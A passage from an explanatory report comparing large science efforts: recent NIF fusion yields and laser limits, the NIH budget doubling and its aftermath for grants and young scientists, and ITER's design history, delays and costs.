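| August 8, 2021 | 1.9 | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| December 5, 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 30, 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 7, 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The last two shots used the same target design and almost the same laser energy, yet the second released 72 percent more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and more accurate laser delivery. Because small improvements can have such a large effect, further records are more likely, but the yield is still hard to predict.

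NIF had achieved a target gain above 1 eight times by late May 2025 and has since begun to put the results to use. In June a team led by Los Alamos obtained 2.4 MJ from a cylinder with windows that let X-rays out, for studying how they affect materials. On October 1 Livermore exposed weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot to help assess whether a new warhead, the W87-1, could survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

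### Gain against electricity

Target gain leaves out the energy it takes to run the laser. Less than 1 percent of the electricity NIF draws becomes laser light on the target, according to Hurricane, so the 2.08 MJ of the record shot required at least 208 MJ of electricity. The fuel released 8.6 MJ, as heat and fast neutrons rather than electricity, which is a gain of at most 0.041 over the electricity used. The same calculation gives at most 0.015 for the shot of December 2022.

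A power plant would need a much more efficient laser. A plant that turned 40 percent of its fusion energy into electricity would need a target gain of 250 just to power a laser that is 1 percent efficient. With a laser that is 10 percent efficient, it would need a gain of 25, and a gain of 100 would produce four times the electricity the laser used. Michael Campbell, a laser fusion expert at the University of Rochester, told Cartlidge that commercial plants would require target gains of 50 to 100, probably from beams that strike the capsule directly. Their lasers would also have to fire several times a second. Companies working on laser fusion are pursuing more efficient lasers. NIF was not designed to meet these requirements, and its poor efficiency does not make it a worse weapons experiment.

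### Damaged lenses and the planned upgrade

The lenses that worried reviewers in 1999 are still a weak point. When NIF opened, they could not withstand repeated shots at 1.8 MJ, and Livermore kept the laser running by developing tougher surfaces and routinely repairing and replacing damaged parts. Recently debris has begun to cause new damage, mostly in 32 of the 192 beams. Gordon Brunton, NIF's director, reported in February 2026 that the laboratory had temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. Every shot above breakeven in the table used more than that. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blamed the problem on late funding for refurbishment. He said the cause was understood and repairs to the 32 beams were half finished. He expected to return to 2.05 MJ in the summer and to decide in fiscal 2027 whether 2.2 MJ was safe.

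Livermore also plans to add laser glass to empty amplifier slots, raising the maximum laser energy to 2.6 MJ. With enough funding, the upgraded laser would start in 2032, and the laboratory expects more than 30 MJ of fusion energy from it. That would be about three and a half times the record, using 25 percent more laser energy. Such a jump is plausible near a threshold, and the designers can now extrapolate from burning targets, which they couldn't do in 2009. But the forecast again relies on simulations to predict results beyond the tested range.

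### Persistence or a premature machine

NIF's supporters can fairly say that persistence worked. Some critics had doubted that NIF would ever ignite a target, and in 2012 several reviewers wondered whether its laser was powerful enough. NIF has now produced four times the energy its beams delivered, without a larger laser. The later progress came from several years of work on capsules, cylinders and laser pulses, and the government would have stopped too soon if it had judged NIF by its first deadline.

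NIF survived its failure to reach ignition in 2012 partly because weapons scientists had also been using it since 2009 for experiments without ignition. Livermore's large mirror machine had no second group of users, and the government closed it in 1986 before it ran a fusion experiment. The weapons program also managed without ignition for longer than NIF's early advocates had implied it could. Officials told GAO in 2010 that missing the 2012 date would do no immediate harm, although they expected the consequences to grow.

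The other reading, that the government built the machine before anyone could predict what it would do, is true, but it explains the overrun better than the failure to ignite. If Livermore had finished its research on the lenses and tested a full prototype beam, it could have avoided some expensive changes and given Congress an honest estimate of the cost. More analysis of the capsules would probably have helped less, because the codes were wrong about conditions that no smaller laser could reproduce. Scientists needed NIF, or something close to it, to discover those errors. The government could reasonably have built it for that purpose, but it had no good basis for promising ignition by 2003 or for planning a three-year campaign around a prediction that nobody had been able to check.

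The outcome also depended partly on luck. The simulations behind the first campaign indicated that 1.2 to 1.3 MJ would be enough, but the first shot past breakeven took 2.05 MJ, 14 percent more than NIF's design energy. Livermore could go that high only because its engineers had found ways to keep the lenses usable. In 1999 they did not know whether they could, and if the laser had been limited to less than 1 MJ, even persistent work on the targets would probably have failed.

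## The doubling of the NIH budget and its aftermath

Between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health. Unlike the laser at Livermore, the increase had no testable scientific goal. The Senate had voted 98 to 0 in 1997 to endorse the doubling itself. NIH passes most of its money to universities and hospitals, for research on every kind of disease and on basic biology. Some of this research was mature. Biologists sequencing the human genome, for example, had machines that worked and mainly needed to run more of them. In other areas, such as Alzheimer's disease, nobody knew what caused most cases. The doubling is therefore weak evidence about whether money can speed up discovery. It is much more useful for studying how a fast rise and a sudden stop in funding affect the scientists who depend on it.

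The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The third column corrects for the rising price of biomedical research.

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2024 dollars | Compared with 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7 billion | $29.9 billion | −40% |
| 2003 | $27.2 billion | $50.2 billion | – |
| 2006 | $28.6 billion | $46.8 billion | −7% |
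| 2015 | $30.3 billion | $39.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | $47.7 billion | $49.4 billion | −2% |
| 2026 | $47.5 billion | $45.1 billion | −10% |

During the doubling, the budget grew by 14 to 16.5 percent a year. It then grew by 3.2 percent in 2004 and 2.0 percent in 2005, and shrank slightly in 2006. By 2015, inflation and a few small cuts had erased more than half of the real gain. Larger increases from 2016 to 2023 reversed most of that loss, but the budget has been nearly flat since then, and its purchasing power has never returned to its 2003 level.

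### How a budget can grow and still cause a hard landing

NIH usually promises a grant for about four years but pays for it in yearly instalments, each from that year's budget, so most of the money in any year is already committed. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) explains the consequences with a toy model in which every grant lasts exactly four years and costs the same each year. Suppose the budget has long been steady at 100. Grants from the previous three years take 75, leaving 25 for new awards. The budget then grows by 14.87 percent a year for five years, doubling to 200, and stays there.

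| Year | Budget | Committed to earlier grants | Free for new awards | Change in new awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | – |
| 1 | 114.9 | 75.0 | 39.9 | +59% |
| 2 | 132.0 | 89.9 | 42.1 | +6% |
| 3 | 151.6 | 107.0 | 44.6 | +6% |
| 4 | 174.1 | 126.6 | 47.5 | +7% |
| 5 | 200.0 | 134.2 | 65.8 | +38% |
| 6 | 200.0 | 157.9 | 42.1 | −36% |

The money for new awards equals the money released by grants that have just ended plus any increase in the budget. In year 5, the grants from year 1 end and release 39.9, and the budget rises by 25.9, which leaves 65.8 for new awards. In year 6, the grants from year 2 release 42.1 and the budget does not rise, so new awards fall by 36 percent without any budget cut. A hard landing is this kind of fall in new awards and jobs, which happens when fast growth stops while earlier commitments continue.

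New awards in year 6 are still two-thirds higher than before the surge, so the harm depends on how many more people are applying. If 100 scientists competed for the original 25 awards and 200 now compete for 42, the success rate was 25 percent before the surge, 33 percent in year 5 and 21 percent in year 6.

Larson and his colleagues call the underlying principle the Rule of Four. Starting from a steady state, a 1 percent change in the budget changes the money for new awards by 4 percent, because the whole change falls on the quarter of the budget that is not yet committed.

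They also looked for a gentler way to double the budget in the same five years. On a scale that starts at 100, their best path goes to 110, 135, 160, 185 and 200. New awards rise to 35 and then to 50, where they stay, so they never fall. This works because the last increase is small. With growth at a fixed percentage, each increase is bigger than the one before, so the biggest comes just before growth stops. Slowing that growth only partly helps. In the same model, doubling the budget over ten years at 7.18 percent a year still ends with a drop of about 22 percent in new awards.

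The model leaves out a lot. Real grants vary in length, which blurs the peaks. NIH can make new grants smaller or trim the ones already running. Only about half of its money goes to research project grants. Prices rise, so a flat budget buys less each year. The model also ignores how scientists might respond to the growth, such as by hiring people and applying for more grants.

Actual awards swung much less than those in the model. Spending on research project grants rose by about 13 percent in 1999, so the Rule of Four implied a rise of about 50 percent in money for new grants, but the actual rise was 31 percent. Growth slowed to 5 percent by 2002 and picked up to 10 percent in 2003, when the first large batch of four-year grants was ending, as the model would predict. But new money then rose by 2 percent in 2004 and fell by only 5 percent in 2005. Congress was still adding a little each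 year, which limited the fall. Tham, in *Booms and Busts in NIH Funding*, looked separately at NIH's standard grants and also found that money for new projects was more volatile than the total.

### More applications for fewer awards

The R01 is NIH's standard grant for an individual scientist and a small team. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) gives the number of applications and awards for R01s and similar grants. The last row combines the paper's two groups of applicants.

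| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists NIH had not funded before | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate for both groups | 30.9% | 30.2% | 20.7% |

During the doubling, applications and awards both rose by about a fifth, so the success rate hardly changed. Over the next three years awards fell by 19 percent, to below their 1998 level, while applications rose by another 18 percent. Fewer awards and more applications contributed about equally to the fall in the success rate. NIH lost 7 percent of its purchasing power in those years, so awards fell proportionally more than purchasing power did, though less than four times as much.

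Scientists applied more often as their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain that a scientist who needs one grant to keep a laboratory open can send in two proposals when one no longer looks safe. This is rational for each scientist, but it lowers everyone's success rate and takes up reviewers' time. The share of proposals for new projects that succeeded at the first attempt fell from 17 percent in 2003 to 8 percent in 2006. Many of the others succeeded after revision, perhaps a year later. Robert Siliciano, who studies HIV at Johns Hopkins University, told a Senate panel in 2007 that he used to spend about 30 percent of his time applying for grants and now spent 60 percent. He was asking for more money, but the figures on repeat applications make his complaint believable.

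The decline continued after 2006. Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2012), in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, put the success rate for all NIH research project grants at 31 percent in 1998 and 18 percent in 2011.

The average award for a new R01 project also rose, from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, not adjusted for inflation. NIH enlarged grants partly to avoid starting more projects than it could sustain. This was sensible while the budget was surging, but afterward each grant cost more to replace.

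The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the other research at American universities, grew more modestly than that of NIH. Between 1997 and 2006 the NSF raised its average award by 72 percent and the number of awards by only 13 percent, hoping that scientists with larger grants would write fewer proposals. Instead they wrote 58 percent more, and the success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent, almost exactly as it did at NIH. Success rates can therefore fall this much without a boom and bust. Some of the decline at NIH would probably have happened without the doubling, because the number of scientists grew and each grant became more expensive.

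### Buildings, salaries and postdocs

Universities had planned for the growth to continue. Gomez Diaz and colleagues describe how research institutions across the country put up buildings and hired scientists to fill them, expecting future grants to repay the cost. NIH grants include money for overhead, such as buildings and administration, as well as for the research itself. They can also pay part of a scientist's salary, and many researchers at medical schools depend on them for much of their income. This lets a school expand quickly without paying all the salaries itself. When the grants run out, the school still has to pay for the building, and the researcher may lose part of their pay.

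Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorate) do much of the hands-on work in a laboratory. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. Much of the increase in postdocs came from abroad. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that admissions to biomedical doctoral programs rose by 23 percent in five years. A doctorate takes about five years, so many of these students finished after the budget had stopped growing.

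The shortage of permanent jobs began before the doubling. In the life sciences, there were 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured professors in 1987 and 77 in 1999. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 percent could expect a position in academic research.

The average age at which scientists won their first R01 had also been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The share of grants that went to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2005. Larson and colleagues attribute about two years of the increase in age to the doubling, because established scientists were better placed to win the extra grants. Freeman and Van Reenen fault NIH for not using the money to reverse the trend, but do not blame the doubling for causing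 it. Their criticism is easier to support, since the trend began long before the doubling.

NIH also cut the number of scientists leading research groups in its own laboratories by 9 percent, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

### The case for smooth growth

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that Congress picked the wrong target. In their view, a country benefits from keeping a certain number of scientists at work over many years, so it should decide how much research it wants to sustain and approach that level gradually. They apply a model that economists use for investment in factories, in which the number of working scientists in a year equals the number who stayed from the year before plus the new recruits.

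Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If the government wants 1,500 scientists within five years, the field must add 100 a year and also replace those who leave, which takes 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once the field reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 recruits a year, 56 percent fewer than the year before. Older scientists keep their jobs, and people who have just finished training bear most of the loss. If the expansion takes ten years instead, recruitment peaks at about 123 a year and then drops by 39 percent.

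Their other reason is that rapid expansion is wasteful. They assume that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number built in a year, building 100 laboratories in one year causes five times as much disruption as building 20 a year for five years. Studies of companies suggest that adjustment costs for research are high, but exactly how disruption rises with the pace of building is an assumption.

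Fast growth can also raise the price of research. Scientists take years to train, so when the government suddenly wants more research, it has to bid for existing scientists. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that federal research spending had significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys could be 30 to 50 percent too high. The effect was probably smaller in the NIH doubling, because laboratories could recruit postdocs from abroad. Adjusted for consumer prices, the NIH budget grew by 76 percent in those five years. Adjusted for the price of biomedical research, it grew by 66 percent. The price of research therefore rose by about 6 percent relative to consumer prices, and it tends to rise faster than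 they do even without a surge in funding.

Smooth growth is difficult in practice because Congress sets budgets one year at a time. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that NIH add a little to each grant for universities to save and use as bridge funding when growth stops. Gomez Diaz and colleagues simulated a similar reserve at NIH itself. Success rates were steadier and research was more productive than in their simulation of what actually happened. They acknowledge that a reserve would be politically hard to set up. Research agencies generally have to commit each year's appropriation before the year ends.

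They also simulated history without the doubling. In that simulation, the budget grew by about 8 percent a year and overtook the real one shortly after 2009, and scientists did about as much research as with the doubling because they spent less time on grant applications. The result depends partly on the model's assumption that a surge in funding uses up political support and so leads to tighter budgets later. That is plausible, but Congress never offered steady 8 percent growth. Growth at that rate from 1998 would have matched the actual budget by 2008, but NIH would have received about $34 billion less over the decade. It was reasonable for scientists to take the money while Congress was willing to give it. Even in 2015, at its lowest point after the doubling, the budget bought 30 percent more research than in 1998.

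Medical research groups now ask for steadier growth. *The Ad Hoc Group Fiscal Year 2027 Recommendation* (Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research, 2026) calls for "sustained, predictable growth" and cites past expert advice that the NIH budget should grow at 4 to 6 percent above inflation.

### Did the money produce more science?

American biomedical laboratories published more papers every year after 1999, but the number grew no faster than before, as the biophysicist Frederick Sachs pointed out in *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* (The Scientist, 2007). Sachs argued that a delay between funding and publication could explain this only if it were longer than ten years, while NIH grants run for three to five. Freeman and Van Reenen accept his figures but caution that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. Counting papers also gives a trivial result the same weight as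 a major discovery.

Hur and colleagues used surveys of 3,669 biomedical postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare postdocs before and after the budget increase. Postdocs stayed longer in their jobs afterward, but on average they did not publish significantly more papers each. American citizens accounted for the longer stays, while permanent residents from abroad published more. Because the study measured output per person, total output would still have risen if the number of postdocs grew. The surveys also asked about papers from the previous five years, so the 2001 answers included some work that predated the increase.

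In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) found that a standard NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. NIH tries to fund the best scientists, so simply comparing those with and without grants would be misleading. Instead, they used applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. NIH mostly funds the applications that reviewers score best until the money runs out, so applicants on either side of the cutoff are much alike, and a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

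Jacob and Lefgren think that many scientists who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere, so both groups were doing funded research, and the result does not mean that $1.7 million of research yields one paper. If a scientist turned down by NIH wins a foundation grant instead, someone else may go without. The comparison does not count that person's lost papers, so it could understate what the whole NIH budget achieves.

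Pierre Azoulay of MIT and his colleagues (2019) looked at patents instead, and at whole areas of research rather than individuals. A committee for its scientific field ranks each NIH application against others in that field, and an institute for its disease funds the applications with the best ranks. Equally good proposals can therefore get different decisions, depending on which others each institute happens to be considering. As a result, some areas get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their promise. The researchers traced patents by drug and biotechnology companies back to the science that NIH had funded. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents. Because they followed patents wherever the science was used, they could detect benefits to people who never held the grant. But many patents are worth little, and some valuable findings, such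 as evidence that a treatment does not work, never lead to one.

Neither study can show what the doubling achieved, because both compare winners and losers, or lucky and unlucky areas, within the same system in the same years. A surge raises pay, draws in new people and lets universities build throughout the system, so these effects largely cancel out in the comparison. The hard landing also affects both sides. Multiplying 2.7 patents per $10 million by the billions that Congress added would assume that the last billion bought as much as the first and that the sudden stop did no harm. The studies provide good evidence that ordinary NIH money buys useful research, but they were not designed to measure how much less it buys when it arrives in a rush.

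### The 2009 stimulus and the 2013 cut

During the recession of 2009, Congress gave NIH more than $10 billion in emergency money, equal to a third of its regular budget that year, to commit over two years. A temporary increase is even harder to absorb than a permanent one. In the toy model, if the budget rises from 100 to 125 for one year and NIH spends the extra money on ordinary four-year grants, new awards double that year and fall to zero the next. NIH limited this problem by making many of the stimulus awards for only two years, but laboratories still had to look for other money when the awards ended. The success rate of 18 percent in 2011 is consistent with this account, but the regular budget also fell by 1 percent that year, so the stimulus was not the only cause of the low rate.

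Before automatic spending cuts reduced the budget in 2013, Larson and his colleagues had warned that a cut of 7.8 percent would reduce the money for new awards by 31 percent. The budget fell by 5 percent, which under their Rule of Four should have reduced that money by 20 percent. NIH made about 700 fewer competitive awards than the year before, a fall of roughly 8 percent. It also trimmed grants that were already running, as it had done in 2006, so new awards did not absorb the whole cut. The Rule of Four is therefore better read as a warning of what happens if an agency pays its existing grants in full.

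### Paying for grants up front

The sharpest recent drop in new NIH grants came in fiscal 2025, when the agency estimated that it would make 6,095 new awards, 40 percent fewer than the 10,086 of the year before. Its budget shrank by only 0.6 percent. In 2025 NIH adopted a policy of spending half of its money for new research project grants on awards that it pays in full at the start. Each of these awards takes several years' funding from a single year's budget, which leaves less for other new grants.

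The toy model comes close to this figure. A steady budget of 100 leaves 25 for new awards, enough to start 25 grants that cost 1 a year. If half of that 25 goes to ordinary grants, it starts 12.5 of them. The other half pays for all four years of each grant at once, so it starts only about 3. The total falls from 25 to 15.6, or by 37.5 percent.

In the model, the shortage would also be temporary. Grants that NIH has already paid in full need no money from later budgets, which leaves more for new awards. If NIH keeps the same policy each year, the number of new grants recovers to about 23 in the second year and eventually returns to 25. By then 40 percent of the budget is uncommitted instead of 25 percent, and a 1 percent change in the budget changes the money for new awards by 2.5 percent instead of 4. NIH defended the policy by saying it would make budgets more flexible, and in the long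 run it probably would. But it reduces the number of grants for today's applicants in order to soften the effect of budget cuts on later ones. For fiscal 2026 Congress limited the money for grants paid in full up front to the 2025 level.

The administration had proposed a much more drastic change for 2026, a cut of about 40 percent in the NIH budget, to $27.9 billion. In the toy model, any cut of more than 25 percent leaves nothing for new awards and forces the agency to break existing promises. NIH estimated that it could still make 4,312 new awards, but the plan cut other kinds of research support by 27 to 43 percent. Congress refused and raised the budget by 1 percent. It also kept $1.5 billion for ARPA-H, a separate agency created in 2022 as an alternative to ordinary NIH grants.

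NIH had already broken some promises in 2025 by terminating grants early, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes was historically rare. Its new commitments between February and June were also $8 billion lower than in the same months of 2024, although it caught up by the end of the fiscal year in September. Annual budget figures therefore omit the months when laboratories did not know whether their money was coming.

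In February 2025, NIH also tried to cap its overhead payments at 15 percent of each grant's direct costs. Universities had counted on these payments when they built new laboratories, so a sudden cap could leave them short of money even if the research budget stayed the same. A federal court blocked the change that April, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026. Congress renewed a provision that forbids the administration from changing how it sets overhead rates.

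## ITER, 1985–2026

ITER is an experimental tokamak under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Unlike the NIH budget, which depends on one legislature, it depends on seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its goal is to produce 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power for 400 seconds from 50 MW of heating, a gain (Q) of 10. In 2006 the members expected to switch it on in 2016, and they now expect to do so in 2034. When physicists designed ITER, they could not calculate from theory how well its plasma would hold heat, but most of the delay had other causes.

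### From Geneva to Cadarache

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative but resolved to develop fusion energy together. Europe and Japan joined them, and design work began in 1987. From 1992, teams in San Diego, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan worked on the engineering design of a machine that would be large enough to reach ignition and would cost about €10 billion. The United States withdrew in 1998 because of the price, according to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The remaining partners produced a smaller design in 2001.

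| | 1998 design | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the plasma ring | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Plasma current | 21 million amperes | 15 million amperes |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 500 MW |
| Aim | Ignition | Q of at least 10 |
| Estimated cost | €10 billion | €5 billion |

The partners gave up ignition but kept most of what made the machine scientifically interesting. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at 500 MW they would supply 100 MW of heat, twice as much as the external heaters. Physicists call a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions a burning plasma, and no tokamak has produced one.

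The United States rejoined in 2003, the same year China and South Korea joined. The partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over whether to build in France or Japan, and settled on Cadarache, in France, in 2005. India joined before the seven members signed the treaty in November 2006.

### Extrapolating from smaller machines

The designers had to estimate ITER's confinement time from smaller machines, as ERDA's planners had done in 1976, but they had far more data, from about a dozen tokamaks. They assumed that confinement time is proportional to the product of several measurable quantities, each raised to some power, and looked for the exponents that best matched the data. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear fit.

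The formula they adopted in 1998 has an exponent of 1.97 for the radius, so doubling the radius nearly quadruples the confinement time. The exponent for heating power is −0.69, so doubling the power cuts the confinement time by 38 percent and raises the heat in the plasma by only 24 percent. The table applies the formula to typical values for JET, a European tokamak in Britain and the largest in the data, and to ITER's goal. ITER's plasma would receive 150 MW in all, but roughly a third would leave directly as radiation.

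| Quantity | Exponent | JET example | ITER | Confinement time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current (million amperes) | 0.93 | 3.5 | 15 | 3.9 |
| Radius of the ring (m) | 1.97 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | 0.41 | 7 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Magnetic field (tesla) | 0.15 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Heating power, less radiation (MW) | −0.69 | 20 | 100 | 0.33 |

The remaining terms, for the plasma's shape and the mass of the fuel, are nearly the same for the two machines. Together the factors make ITER's confinement time about seven times JET's, or 3.4 seconds compared with half a second.

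A small error in this forecast would change the expected Q a great deal. In the simplified power balance used earlier for Lawson's criterion, a plasma at 10 keV reaches a Q of only about 6 if it holds its heat 20 percent less well than a Q of 10 requires, and about 19 if it holds its heat 20 percent better. The formula fits existing machines to within roughly that margin, but ITER lies well outside their range. Large tokamaks also tend to carry large currents, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of size and current from these data. None of the plasmas in the data got most of its heat from its own fusion reactions.

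In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025), ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, describes a plan to approach the goal gradually. After deuterium–tritium operation begins in 2039, the operators will aim first for 100 MW of fusion power for 50 seconds, then 500 MW for 50 seconds, and then 500 MW for 300 seconds. They expect to reach a Q of 10 in 2044. They will have more heating power than the 2001 design provided, which makes 500 MW more likely. But if reaching 500 MW takes 70 MW of heating, Q will be only about 7.

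### Disruptions, edge bursts and a new wall

An unstable plasma in a tokamak can lose its heat within thousandths of a second and its current soon afterwards. This is called a disruption. With 100 MW leaking out and a confinement time of 3.4 seconds, ITER's plasma would hold about 340 megajoules, roughly 35 times as much as the JET example, but the wall absorbing this heat is only four or five times as large as JET's. The collapsing current can also accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, and a beam of them can pierce the wall's cooling channels and let water into the machine.

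At the first sign of a disruption, ITER's 27 injectors will fire pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon, 28.5 millimetres across, into the plasma. The pellets shatter on the way in, and the fragments are meant to make the plasma radiate its heat evenly over the wall. Neon radiates well, but too much of it makes the fast electrons harder to avoid. Tests on eight tokamaks supported the method but also showed that the fragments penetrate poorly in some conditions.

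Bursts at the plasma's edge are smaller but more frequent. ITER relies on the high-confinement state that physicists discovered on ASDEX in 1982, in which the pressure rises very steeply at the edge. When this rise becomes too steep, the edge throws out a burst of heat, and then the pressure builds up again. Much of the heat lands on the divertor, the component at the bottom of the vessel that removes helium and exhaust heat. Its tungsten surface already has to withstand 10 to 20 MW per square metre in steady operation. After the 2001 design was finished, physicists in San Diego showed that slightly distorting the magnetic field could suppress the bursts by letting heat leak out steadily. ITER's designers then added 27 coils inside the vessel to produce this distortion.

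The latest big change is to the wall, which will be tungsten instead of beryllium. Some beryllium always gets into the plasma, but it does little harm because it has only four electrons per atom and so radiates weakly. By 2024 physicists better understood what a disruption would do to a beryllium wall. Molten beryllium could bridge the gaps between wall blocks, and currents through these bridges would create forces large enough to break components. Beryllium is also toxic, erodes quickly and traps tritium. Tungsten melts at a much higher temperature, and designers of later reactors had already chosen it.

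But a plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium, because tungsten atoms radiate so strongly. ITER therefore needs the extra heating and a system that coats the wall with boron. Barabaschi reports that the risk to the Q of 10 is low to moderate in simulations. Factories had finished more than half of the blocks that support the wall before the decision, so engineers have to adjust the thickness of the new panels to fit them.

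Operators will start with a temporary wall that has no cooling water to leak, so they can learn to control disruptions before the permanent wall is at risk.

### Paying in parts

Europe, as host, pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost, and each of the other six members pays 9.1 percent. The members contribute mostly components rather than cash, and each orders its components from its own industry through a domestic agency. The central ITER Organization designs the machine, assembles it and answers to the French nuclear regulator.

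This arrangement made it easier to persuade governments to join, because each member spends the money at home and its companies learn to make reactor parts. It also split the manufacture of single components between continents. Japan makes the outer targets of the divertor, Europe the inner targets and the supporting bodies, and Russia the domes between the targets. A Chinese group assembles them. Europe was to build seven of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two, but in 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Each sector is over 14 metres tall and must match its neighbours to within a few millimetres.

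When two parts do not fit, altering one is harder at ITER than in a project with one owner, because the change may add costs for one government to solve a problem in another's component. In 2014 independent reviewers described the project as being in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. Two years later another review praised the new director-general, Bernard Bigot, but found that trust between the central organization and the domestic agencies was "still not deep" (Kramer, 2016, *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*). The design was then 89 percent complete, six years after construction had begun. Livermore had also begun building NIF before finishing essential research.

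The treaty also leaves the members little power over one another. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Russia remains a full partner despite European sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. ITER still needs Russian parts.

### What caused the delays

The pandemic closed factories, slowed shipping and made inspections difficult. It did not cause the first nine years of delay, because the members had moved the start from 2016 to 2025 before the pandemic began. By October 2020 ITER was saying publicly that it could not meet the 2025 date either.

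Two manufacturing faults caused much of the later trouble. Welding had shrunk and warped the steel vessel sectors, so the edges to be joined were up to two centimetres out of place. The other fault was in the thermal shield, silver-plated panels that keep the vessel's heat from reaching the extremely cold magnets. In late 2021, leak tests found cracks in the shield's cooling pipes, where chlorine left over from the silver plating had attacked steel already stressed by bending and welding. Contractors had to replace between 11 and 23 kilometres of pipe, depending on the account.

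Engineers had already lowered one finished module into the pit, and in July 2023 they lifted it out. Taking it apart took about six months, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026). Workers spent about three years rebuilding the edges of the sectors with weld metal and machining them back to shape.

Engineers have long known that steel shrinks when welded and that chlorine can crack stressed stainless steel, so neither fault came from a gap in fusion science. Better quality control would probably have caught both before assembly. The ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) acknowledges quality failures in design, manufacturing and "project culture", as well as overly optimistic planning. The regulator also halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding. Because these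 problems overlapped, nobody can say how many years of delay each caused.

Physics contributed to ITER's delay mainly by requiring a large machine. With the magnets available in the 1990s, only a large tokamak could hold heat for long enough, and it needed parts that no factory had made before. Designers also had to revise the machine as physicists learned more about edge bursts and disruptions. Experiments failed at ZETA and NIF, but ITER has not yet run a plasma, so none of its delay so far came from a failed experiment.

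### Four baselines

A baseline is the agreed scope, schedule and cost against which ITER measures delay. The table combines figures from Physics World, Kramer and the ITER Organization. The 2006 cost is the estimate for the 2001 design.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium–tritium | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019, soon moved to 2020 | 2027 | €13–15 billion |
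| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €18–22 billion to first operation |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more than before |

Some accounts give 2018 as the original start date. By the dates in the table, first operation was nine or ten years away each time the members approved a plan.

The last row makes the latest delay look worse than it is. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test at 100,000 amperes, less than 1 percent of the full current. Engineers would then have opened the machine to install the divertor and other missing parts. Barabaschi called the test "rather symbolic". ITER is now due to start in 2034 with those parts in place and begin more than two years of research. The target date for full current has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the date for deuterium–tritium operation by four.

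### Why nobody knows the total cost

ITER has no single budget. The treaty fixes each member's share of the parts, and each member pays whatever those parts cost in its own country, so estimating the total means extrapolating from the members that publish figures. In 2016 Europe expected to spend €6.6 billion on its contributions up to first operation. If that was 45 percent of all the parts, the parts would cost €14.7 billion. Adding the €6.9 billion that the central organization needed would bring the total to €21.6 billion, near the top of that organization's own estimate.

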